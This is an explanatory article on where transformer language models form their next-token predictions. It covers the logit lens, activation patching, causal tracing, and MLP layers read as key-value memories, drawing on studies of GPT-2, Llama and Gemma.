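# Where in a transformer's layers a next-token prediction is formed

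## What it means for a prediction to form at a depth

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers that run one after another, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Only the last layer has to produce a prediction, but the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) turned GPT-2's intermediate states into predictions as well, and found that they often came close to the final one long before the last layer. Researchers have since tried to determine the depth at which a prediction forms. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network carries out, and it has practical uses. Correcting a single fact by editing a model's weights requires knowing which layer to edit, and stopping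 at the layer where the answer is already fixed would save computation.

The published answers disagree, in part because they concern different events. To see how, one needs a picture of what a layer does.

### The transformer as a running sum

Most of this research concerns decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT and Llama models. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model and the subject of much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 1,600 numbers each.

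From there on the model keeps one vector of that size, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer changes it only by adding something to it. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers compute what is added. An attention head moves information from one token to another. It assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, passes it through a fixed matrix and adds the result at the current position. An MLP layer works on a single position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both take in a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, but add their output to the stream itself.

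Let h(l) be the residual stream at one position after layer l, a(l) the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) the output of its MLP layer. The update, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it, is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

and so, after the last layer L,

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

Each layer only adds to the embedding h(0). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based a method on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and noted that the attention output a(l) splits further into one term per head.

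To make a prediction from h(L), the model normalises it once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the result. If one token's logit is g higher than another's, that token is e^g times as probable, regardless of the other 50,255 logits.

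The final normalisation is the one obstacle to splitting the prediction up by layer. In the version that recent models use, it divides the vector by s, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Fold those constants into the unembedding, and write u(R) and u(V) for the resulting vectors of the right token and a rival. The gap between their logits is then

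gap = [u(R) − u(V)] · h(L) / s.

Because s depends on all of h(L), this expression becomes a sum of independent parts only if we fix s at the value it took in the run under study. The dot product then distributes over the additions, so the embedding contributes [u(R) − u(V)] · h(0) / s, the first layer contributes [u(R) − u(V)] · [a(1) + m(1)] / s, and each later layer contributes a term of the same form. The older LayerNorm used in GPT-2 also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant vector. The subtraction is linear and the constant adds one fixed term, so the decomposition still works, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains.

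Researchers call this direct logit attribution. In one worked case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the parts add up to within 0.04 logits of the true gap of 4.31. A layer's total can hide large contributions that offset each other. In the same case, the final layer adds only 0.7 to the gap, but features within it related to verifying and checking add 3.5, and other features cancel most of that.

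A layer's share counts only its direct contribution to the output. If layer 10 writes something that has no effect on the logits until an MLP in layer 30 responds to it, the whole effect is counted in layer 30's share. The split is an exact account of what each layer added directly, but it doesn't show which layers were necessary for the prediction.

### Depth and position

A transformer has a residual stream at every token position, so a location inside it is specified by both a layer and a token position. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces a grid of 480 states after the embeddings. Information moves only upward through the layers. It also moves only forward through the text, because an attention head has access only to its own position and earlier ones.

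The correct continuation of the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" is "Seattle". The model predicts the next token from the final position, at "downtown", but it can compute information about the Space Needle several tokens earlier, at "le", the last token of the name. An attention head must then carry that information forward before it can affect the answer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found states that strongly influence factual answers in the middle layers at the last subject token and in the last layers at the final position. The claim that the fact "comes in at the middle layers" refers to the subject token, and "Seattle" may still appear at the final position only in much later layers.

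The model also makes a prediction at every position, and the depth at which it forms can differ between positions even when the predicted token is the same. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, which predicts "artist" as the next token at two places in the same text. The prediction stays the same from layer 25 onward after "wanted", but only from layer 40 onward after "the".

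### Reading a state and replacing it

The simplest way to inspect a cell of the grid is to treat it as though it were the last layer. The logit lens does this:

lens(l) = W · Norm(h(l))

where W is the unembedding and Norm the model's final normalisation. The normalisation belongs there because training fitted W to normalised vectors, a point that *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) makes explicit. The output is a full ranking of the vocabulary for each layer and position. The method implicitly treats the remaining layers as if they would pass the vector on unchanged, which is its main weakness.

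Activation patching replaces a model's internal state instead of reading it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first (clean) prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the second (corrupted) prompt, overwrites one vector with the saved version, and records how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers, positions or components gives a map of effects. What the map locates depends on how the prompts differ. If the first prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the experiment would have located the language of the text instead of the landmark. Putting a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a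 corrupted vector into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other. Causal tracing, the variant behind the best-known claims about factual recall, corrupts the subject with random noise and restores clean states one at a time.

Ablation is cruder because it removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and so disturbs everything the component was doing, relevant or not. Its results also depend on which token positions are ablated. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. For the token being predicted, late layers mattered about as much as early ones. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones, the second half of the layers made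 hardly any difference, except for a few at the very top.

Reading a hidden state and copying it into another run can give different results for the same layer and token. Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 20 to the token "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Presumably the later layers combine the landmark with the request for a city.

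### Three meanings of "formed"

In the loosest sense, a prediction has formed at the earliest layer where a readout ranks the eventual output first. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, use this to measure the least computation a token needs, reading each layer through a logit lens with a trained correction. This measure can place a prediction too early. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, they found that more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer came from the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early top-ranked tokens were no longer ranked first by the end. If a common word such as "the" ranks first by default, the prediction will seem to have formed at layer 1 whenever "the" is the output.

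A stricter definition places the prediction at its settling depth, the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same to the end. Lioubashevski and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, call this settling "saturation". In one of their GPT-2 XL examples, the top token, "toy", settles at layer 44 of 48. The second-ranked token, "ball", settles one layer later, and the third, "ribbon", one layer after that, so the rest of the ranking is still changing after the top token is fixed.

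Both of these are facts about a readout, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, classes the logit lens as correlational. In the causal sense, a prediction forms at the layers whose removal changes the answer. These may be far from the layers where the answer becomes readable. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) examines audio-language models that judge from a recording whether the speaker is cognitively impaired. At the final prompt position, the logit lens doesn't match the accuracy of the model's own answer until about two-thirds of the way up the layers. Between 77% and 92% of the neurons the study selected for their causal influence lie below that point.

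A toy example with four layers shows how all three meanings differ. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, the embedding favours neither, and the layers add +0.2, −0.5, +1.5 and +0.8 to the correct token's logit lead over the other.

| Layer | Adds to gap | Gap so far | Token in the lead | Final gap without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | right | +1.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | rival | +2.5 |
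| 3 | +1.5 | +1.2 | right | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +2.0 | right | +1.2 |

The right token first leads at layer 1, loses the lead at layer 2, then regains it at layer 3 and keeps it from then on, so it settles at layer 3. But the right token still wins if we remove any one layer and hold the contributions of the others fixed, so by the causal test, taken literally, the prediction did not form at any layer.

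A graded measure shows effects too small to flip the answer. With all four layers in place, the right token has a probability of 88%. Removing layer 3 lowers this to 62%, the largest drop from any single removal, and removing layer 2 raises it to 92%. Experimenters therefore mostly report changes in probability or in the logit gap, and not just whether the answer flipped. Removing layers 3 and 4 together does flip the answer, with a final logit gap of −0.3.

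The condition that the other layers stay fixed is important, but it fails in a real ablation because later layers recompute their outputs from whatever they now receive. If layer 4 adds its 0.8 only in response to something layer 3 wrote, removing layer 3 lowers the gap by 2.3 instead of 1.5, and the rival wins. Layer 4 might instead compensate for the removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components make up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, layer 4 would add an extra 1.05, and the final gap would fall only from 2.0 to 1.55. Layer 3 would then look less important than layer 4, whose removal still lowers the gap by 0.8.

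Testing one site at a time can't fully untangle such dependencies. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching misses in an idealised case where the output is a cubic function of the patched sites. It misses 30% of the dimensions of that class of functions with two sites and 71.4% with five. A claim that a prediction forms at layer 20 is therefore incomplete without the signal, the token position and the model, and, if it rests on an intervention, a description of how the other layers were allowed to change.

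Researchers have used these methods to develop four accounts of where predictions form. In the first, MLP layers act as memories whose outputs add up to the answer. In the second, the model retrieves facts at the subject's name and copies them forward to the final position. In the third, circuits of attention heads at particular depths produce the answer. In the fourth, some layers build context and others form the output. The accounts differ on what a vocabulary readout of a middle layer shows, and on whether a causal effect at a layer means that the fact is stored there. Researchers also disagree about whether the locations found in one architecture are the same in others, and whether harder predictions take more layers.

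## Predictions built up by MLP memories

The MLP in a standard transformer layer has about twice as many weights as the attention heads (8d² against 4d², where d is the length of the residual stream vector), but most research on transformers up to 2020 concentrated on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that MLP layers store patterns from the training text, each paired with the words that tend to follow it. If so, the prediction at the final position builds up layer by layer, as each layer matches patterns in the text so far and raises the logits of suitable next words. The additions that researchers can read as words come mostly from the upper half of the stack.

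### The MLP layer as a lookup

Without its bias terms, an MLP layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the normalised residual stream at one position, written as a row of d numbers. K and V are matrices with one row of d numbers per neuron, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Write k(i) and v(i) for the i-th rows of K and V. Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives one dot product, x · k(i), for each neuron. The function f turns each dot product into a coefficient, c(i) = f(x · k(i)), and multiplying by V adds up the rows of V in those proportions:

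FF(x) = c(1)v(1) + c(2)v(2) + c(3)v(3) + …

So each neuron has a key, k(i), which determines when it is active, and a value, v(i), which it adds to the residual stream. (Attention heads have keys and values of their own, which are unrelated.)

An older design, the neural memory of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, has almost the same formula:

MN(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

A key-value memory differs from an MLP only in using softmax in place of the activation function f. Suppose a layer has two memories, with dot products of 2 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, while ReLU gives coefficients of 2 and 0. If the dot products are −1 and −4, softmax gives the same weights because the difference is still 3, but ReLU gives zero for both, so the layer adds nothing. Because its coefficients don't have to sum to one, an MLP can leave the residual stream unchanged when no memory matches the input,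 or add hundreds of values at once.

Llama and Gemma models use a gated version of the MLP. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) explains that each neuron in this version has two input vectors, and its coefficient is the product of two terms, one for each vector. The output is still a weighted sum of values.

This algebra holds for any MLP, including one with random weights. When we call a trained layer a memory, we also claim that its keys respond to recognisable patterns and that its values favour words likely to follow those patterns.

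### What the keys match and what the values favour

Geva and colleagues tested both claims on a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total. They picked 160 keys at random, ten per layer, and for each one retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Three texts out of 25 is a low bar, and only one person judged each key. The share of retrieved texts that fitted some pattern is better evidence, and it was between 65% and 80%, depending on the layer.

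In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, often a shared last word. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. A key in layer 13 responded to text that broke off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Another in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows with no obvious shared wording. A test on 1,600 other keys, which needed no annotators, gave a consistent result. Deleting the last token of a key's trigger text changed the key's coefficient more than deleting the first, but less so in the upper layers.

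The researchers multiplied each value v(i) by the unembedding, much as the logit lens does with a whole residual stream, and noted the top-ranked token. They then checked whether this token came next in the training text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

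That baseline is too easy to beat because it treats all of the model's roughly 268,000 tokens as equally likely. A value that always ranked "the" first would do far better than 0.0004% because "the" is so common. Individual cases are more convincing. One value in layer 15 ranks "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 trigger texts, including one that continued "owing in large part". Of the 100 values with the most confident top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and for 46 of the 100, the top token was the next word in at least one of their key's top 50 texts.

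In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) loosened the criterion and checked whether a value's 30 top-ranked tokens had something in common, regardless of which word came next. Annotators looked for themes shared by at least four of these tokens in 160 values from the WikiText model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. The top tokens of one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those of a layer 6 value in the WikiText model included adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". In the WikiText model, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted a theme, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same statistics. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

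These themes appeared at every depth, including the layers where the earlier study had found almost no agreement between keys and values. The two results are compatible because a value in layer 3, for example, may favour a family of related words without favouring the one that comes next, and may matter mainly as input to later layers. The presence of readable themes in every layer is not evidence that the prediction itself forms throughout the stack.

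### How one value changes a logit

Geva and colleagues call each weighted value, c(i)v(i), a sub-update. Let u(w) be the unembedding vector of token w. The sub-update then adds

c(i) × [u(w) · v(i)]

to the logit of w. The part in brackets is a static score, which the weights alone determine. The coefficient c(i) depends on the text and is the same for every token. (In a model with a final normalisation one also divides by s, as in the decomposition by layer above. Leaving it out changes the picture only moderately: in GPT-2, the 30 top tokens of a value with and without normalisation overlap by 64.5% on average.)

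In an invented example, a neuron's value raises the scores of words for drinks, and the text gives the neuron a coefficient of 2.5. The vocabulary has only three tokens, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Static score | Logit before | Added | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.8 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 6.0 | 27% | 68% |
| bread | 0.1 | 5.0 | +0.25 | 5.25 | 72% | 32% |
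| gravel | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.2% |

This single neuron moves "coffee" from second place to first. With a coefficient of 0.5, it would add only 0.4 to "coffee" and 0.05 to "bread", so "bread" would stay ahead. Each unit of the coefficient raises "coffee" by 0.7 more than "bread", so "coffee" overcomes the initial gap of 1.0 once the coefficient exceeds about 1.43.

The logit of "bread" also rises, yet its probability drops by more than half. A positive score raises a token's probability only if competing tokens gain less. This makes it harder to tell whether MLP layers work by promoting good candidates or by suppressing bad ones.

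### From many memories to one prediction

Predictions rarely come from one neuron. On 4,000 passages that the WikiText model had not seen in training, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once. Geva and colleagues compared the top token of each layer's summed output with the top token of every single value in that layer. In every layer, the sum's top token differed from that of every value in at least about 68% of cases. When it did match that of some value, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and 43% of the inputs were shorter than five tokens. Perhaps individual neurons store predictions for very frequent patterns, and other patterns require a combination of neurons.

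The same thing happens when the layer adds the MLP output to the residual stream. The stream's top token usually stays the same. When it changes, the new top token is usually a third token, which the 2020 study calls a "compromise" prediction, and seldom the MLP's own top token. Suppose the stream gives tokens A, B and C logits of 5, 4 and 1, and the MLP adds 0, 2 and 3. The top token is A in the stream and C in the MLP output, but the totals are 5, 6 and 4, so B becomes the top token.

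The researchers conjectured from such cases that an MLP layer might act as a veto, lowering the current leader's score so that another candidate wins. In the example, a veto would add −2, 0 and +1, making the totals 3, 4 and 2, and B would win again. The promotion and veto versions give identical probabilities because their totals differ by 2 for every token. The top-ranked tokens alone therefore don't show whether the MLP promoted B or vetoed the leader.

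In 2022, Geva and colleagues examined sub-updates in the WikiText model and a 24-layer GPT-2, using 2,000 passages. They averaged the scores that the ten largest sub-updates in a layer gave to tokens that had just become the top prediction and would stay there, and to tokens that had just lost that position. In GPT-2, the highest score for tokens that became the top prediction averaged 8.5, the lowest averaged −4.9, and the mean was 1.3. For tokens that lost the top position, the figures were 4.0, −3.6 and 0.1. Since the sub-updates did not strongly lower the scores of these tokens overall, Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

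This counts against the veto conjecture, though less decisively than the signs suggest, since a score near zero still lowers a token's probability when others gain. The ten largest sub-updates also typically make up only around 5% of the total size of all sub-updates in a layer. The pattern breaks down in the last few layers of both models, where some sub-updates push the leading token down strongly. The study traced these extremes to less than 2% of the values. Some of these values, in the upper layers, promote rare tokens, and others, at all depths, promote very common ones. Researchers have since studied neurons with this kind of general function, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists work on neurons that regulate the model's confidence and its preference for frequent tokens.

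The 2020 study found that in roughly a third of cases, the residual stream in the bottom few layers already ranked the model's eventual output first. The proportion grew quickly from layer 10 onward. That early one-third share may be specific to the model studied. The follow-up recorded the layer at which each prediction settled, for 10,000 predictions in each model. The figures below are sums of its layer-by-layer percentages.

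| Part of the stack | WikiText model (16 layers) | GPT-2 (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 29% | 6% |
| Second quarter | 7% | 6% |
| Third quarter | 19% | 15% |
| Last quarter | 46% | 73% |

In GPT-2, a third of predictions settle only at the last layer. In both models, most predictions settle in the upper half of the layers, but the large group that settles early in the other model is almost absent from GPT-2. These figures describe the whole residual stream, including attention output, so they show when a prediction settles but not whether the MLP layers caused it to settle.

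### Turning memories on and moving them

Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's MLP values for ones that favour words like "safe" and "thank", picked ten by hand, and fixed their coefficients at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of values mattered a good deal, since ten that an automatic toxicity scorer had rated harmless reduced the share only to 52.7%. All ten hand-picked values were in layers 14 to 23, and the researchers didn't try a matching set from lower layers. The experiment shows that these values can change GPT-2's output when their coefficients are fixed, but not how much they contribute to its predictions in ordinary use.

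The same study used sub-updates to decide when to stop computing. At each layer of the WikiText model, a simple rule compared the ten largest sub-updates with those from earlier examples that had settled at that layer. Stopping by this rule gave the full model's top token 94.1% of the time and skipped 20% of the layers. Classifiers trained on the residual stream did about as well, with 94.4% accuracy and 18.8% of layers skipped. A handful of MLP neurons therefore carry information about whether a prediction has settled, at least in a model where many predictions settle early.

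Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found an MLP layer that changes the model's answer. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, a prompt with one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. At the final position, the logit lens ranked "Poland" first in layers 15 to 18. The MLP in layer 19 changed the top-ranked answer to "Warsaw", which stayed first in all later layers.

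Next they saved the vector that this MLP had added and used it in a run on an unrelated prompt, the meaningless repeating sequence "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", for which the model predicted "China". When the saved vector replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23, the prediction became "Beijing". Across many countries, the procedure made the right capital the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for the past tense in 7.8%. Even where it failed, the vector usually raised the rank of the correct answer. For world capitals, the correct city rose on average from about tenth place to third.

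The result supports the idea that upper MLP layers write the answer, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that they store a table listing Poland next to Warsaw. Adding a fixed vector o changes the logit gap between "Beijing" and "Warsaw" by [u(Beijing) − u(Warsaw)] · o / s. Apart from the scale s, this change is the same whether the model was about to predict "China" or "Poland". If we ignore the later attention layers, the choice of city must come from the state to which the vector is added. The vector seems to encode something more general, such as "from country to capital". The modest success rate is consistent with there also being a part that is specific to each country and does not transfer. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests that failures may also occur because hidden states encode things like spelling, while this kind of arithmetic works only in the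 part of the state that concerns meaning.

Merullo and colleagues found the pattern only for one-to-one relations. They did not find it for questions about a person's nationality or a country's language, where several inputs can share an answer. The transfer of capitals and past tenses was also weaker in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

This pattern also depended on whether the answer was already in the prompt. When the text had stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16, without "Poland" appearing beforehand. In another task, the model had to name the colour of an object. If the example answer was "silver", the model could copy "brown" from the text, but if it was "Silver", the model had to produce "Brown", which the text didn't contain. The researchers then removed the top 24 MLP layers from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Accuracy dropped to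 1% on the version that required a capital letter, but by only 17% on the copying version. The evidence that late MLP layers supply the answer is therefore strongest when the answer isn't in the text.

### Later evidence from arithmetic and capitals

Arithmetic has produced some of the best evidence for the memory view in more recent models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a run on a different problem. At the final position, the MLPs in the middle and late layers had strong effects, while only a few attention heads mattered, mostly by copying the numbers and the operator forward. A linear classifier trained to extract the answer from the residual stream became accurate only from layer 16.

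Nikankin and colleagues then studied single neurons, explicitly using the key-value interpretation. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value raises the logits of numbers in that range. When the correct answer is 158, this neuron raises its logit slightly, and neurons that respond to other properties of the problem raise it further. The model kept most of its performance when the researchers left about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) unchanged and set the others in those layers to their averages. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind.

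Some of these neurons don't favour any answer directly. When a neuron responds to only one of the two numbers, its value often encodes an intermediate feature for later layers to use. So even in the upper half, some of what MLP layers write makes little sense as a list of next words.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and looked for the neurons that most influenced the output. From 257 candidates, they selected 23 whose automatic descriptions made sense. Neurons related to Dallas were in layers 0 and 5, and those related to Texas were in layers 6 and 21. Neurons that promote naming a capital were between layers 17 and 23, and those that promote "Austin" were in layers 30 and 31, the last two. Because the neurons were selected by hand, the sequence probably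 looks tidier than it is. But for most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single capital-related neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

### Neurons compared with learned features

By this time many researchers had given up on single neurons as units of analysis, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately on a model's internal vectors, that rewrites each vector y as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

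y ≈ ReLU(yE + b)D + b′

The rows of D are the dictionary's entries, called features, and the matrix E determines which of them are active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Apart from the bias terms, the formula is the same as an MLP layer's, with E as the keys and D as the values. An MLP layer therefore already has its own dictionary, which raises the question of whether the learned dictionary is any easier to interpret.

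Ye, Suzuki and colleagues made the comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), using a standard set of benchmarks. The table shows some of their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, in the middle of the stack. The first column shows how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict when that feature is active. The second shows how well a few features identify a given concept, and the third shows the share of the variance in the layer's output that the features reproduce.

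| Source of features | Description score | Concept detection | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.85 | 70% |
| All MLP neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Ten most active MLP neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 100% |

The autoencoder scores slightly higher on both interpretability measures, but the neurons do better on a measure of whether a simple concept is scattered over several features. More worryingly, a network with random weights detects concepts almost as well as the trained one, so these benchmarks can show that neurons and learned features are similar, but not that either explains the computation well. The ten most active neurons are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

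One of the researchers also rated 50 MLP neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. In 2020, annotators found a pattern for every key, but they were studying a different model and needed only three related texts out of 25 to identify a pattern. Still, the claim that every neuron holds a recognisable memory now looks too strong.

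*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In Gemma 3 4B, these copies account for almost none of the feature activity in early layers but more than half from the middle of the model onward. Ye and colleagues had found close matches for only 3.2% of transcoder features, but they used a stricter threshold and counted features rather than measuring activity. Counting features gives a lower figure because the copies are active over ten times as often as other features.

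In the later layers, single neurons are more useful units than their reputation suggests. A strongly active neuron is about as consistent as a transcoder feature, but at lower activations it responds to a mixture of things. Neurons are also poor at picking out specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the transcoder feature and the neuron that best identified the phrase and checked the text that activated each most. The transcoder features were active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neurons in almost none.

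### What the lower layers write

Reading a value as a list of words assumes that the value is in the same space as the output embeddings. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive in 2020 and conceded that it may fail in the lower layers. The near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 could therefore mean either that the values there have little to do with the next word or that they affect it in a form the unembedding cannot decode. The readout alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so some of the apparent concentration in the upper half could come from the method.

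Newer work confirms that the fit with the vocabulary varies with depth. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into several directions, each of which scores a small set of tokens far above or below the rest. These directions were easiest to find in the middle and late layers. In OLMo-2-7B, the tendency of neurons to strongly favour a few tokens appeared early in training and was concentrated in the middle and final layers, so the model learns it rather than inheriting it from the architecture. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes it more reasonable to read early weights as words. In that model, the method described the input weights of layer 4 about as well as those of layer 18 (46% and 47% success rates).

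Causal evidence avoids the vocabulary problem and points to a different role for the lower MLPs. In the arithmetic experiments, the first MLP layer had a clear effect at the positions of the numbers and the operator, several tokens before the answer. MLP layers may also be important at the name of a subject, well before the final position. At the end of the prompt, an MLP layer can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" only after attention heads have brought "Poland" there. The 2022 study left the interaction between MLP layers and attention heads to future work.

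## Facts retrieved at the subject and copied forward

Most of the evidence for MLP memories concerns the final position. For factual questions, other researchers place the main step earlier in the text, at the subject's name. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the name ends at "le" and the model predicts "Seattle" at "of". On this account, lower and middle MLP layers add facts about the Space Needle to the residual stream at "le", and attention heads in the upper layers then copy the city's name to "of".

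Attention heads cannot access later tokens, so the residual stream at "le" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "was designed by". Any retrieval at "le" must therefore cover many facts at once, and a later step has to select the relevant one. A seemingly less wasteful alternative is for heads to carry the name itself to "of", where an MLP layer would turn it into "Seattle", much as "Poland" became "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium. An experiment has to separate token positions as well as layers to distinguish these two mechanisms.

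### Restoring one clean state at a time

Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing for this purpose. It is a form of activation patching in which the clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The words "is in the city of" keep their normal embeddings, so the prompt still indicates that a city comes next, but not which one. The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the residual stream at one layer and position with its value from the clean run.

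Two differences in the probability P of the correct answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run, and 35% when the experimenter restores one state at "le". The total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state is 25, so restoring this one vector recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. The noise has to be strong for this to work, because noise with a standard deviation equal to that of the embeddings barely lowered the probability and left little to restore.

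Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points, from about 27% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last subject token in layer 15 (of 48, counting from 0) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. A clean state in layer 15 also makes the states above it cleaner, so the gains from restoring neighbouring layers overlap and can't be added up as shares of a total. The layer where restoration recovers the most also varies from fact to fact.

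The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The ten-layer window makes the location less precise, but the small effect of any single layer suggests that retrieval accumulates over many layers.

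Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs in these layers retrieve the facts or merely pass on something already there. They fixed the MLP outputs at the last subject token to their values from the corrupted run, then restored clean states as before. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean state in a low layer seems to identify the Space Needle without yet containing the facts about it, and it helps only if the MLPs above can respond to it. Higher up, the state already contains what the later layers need. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such gap between lower and higher layers.

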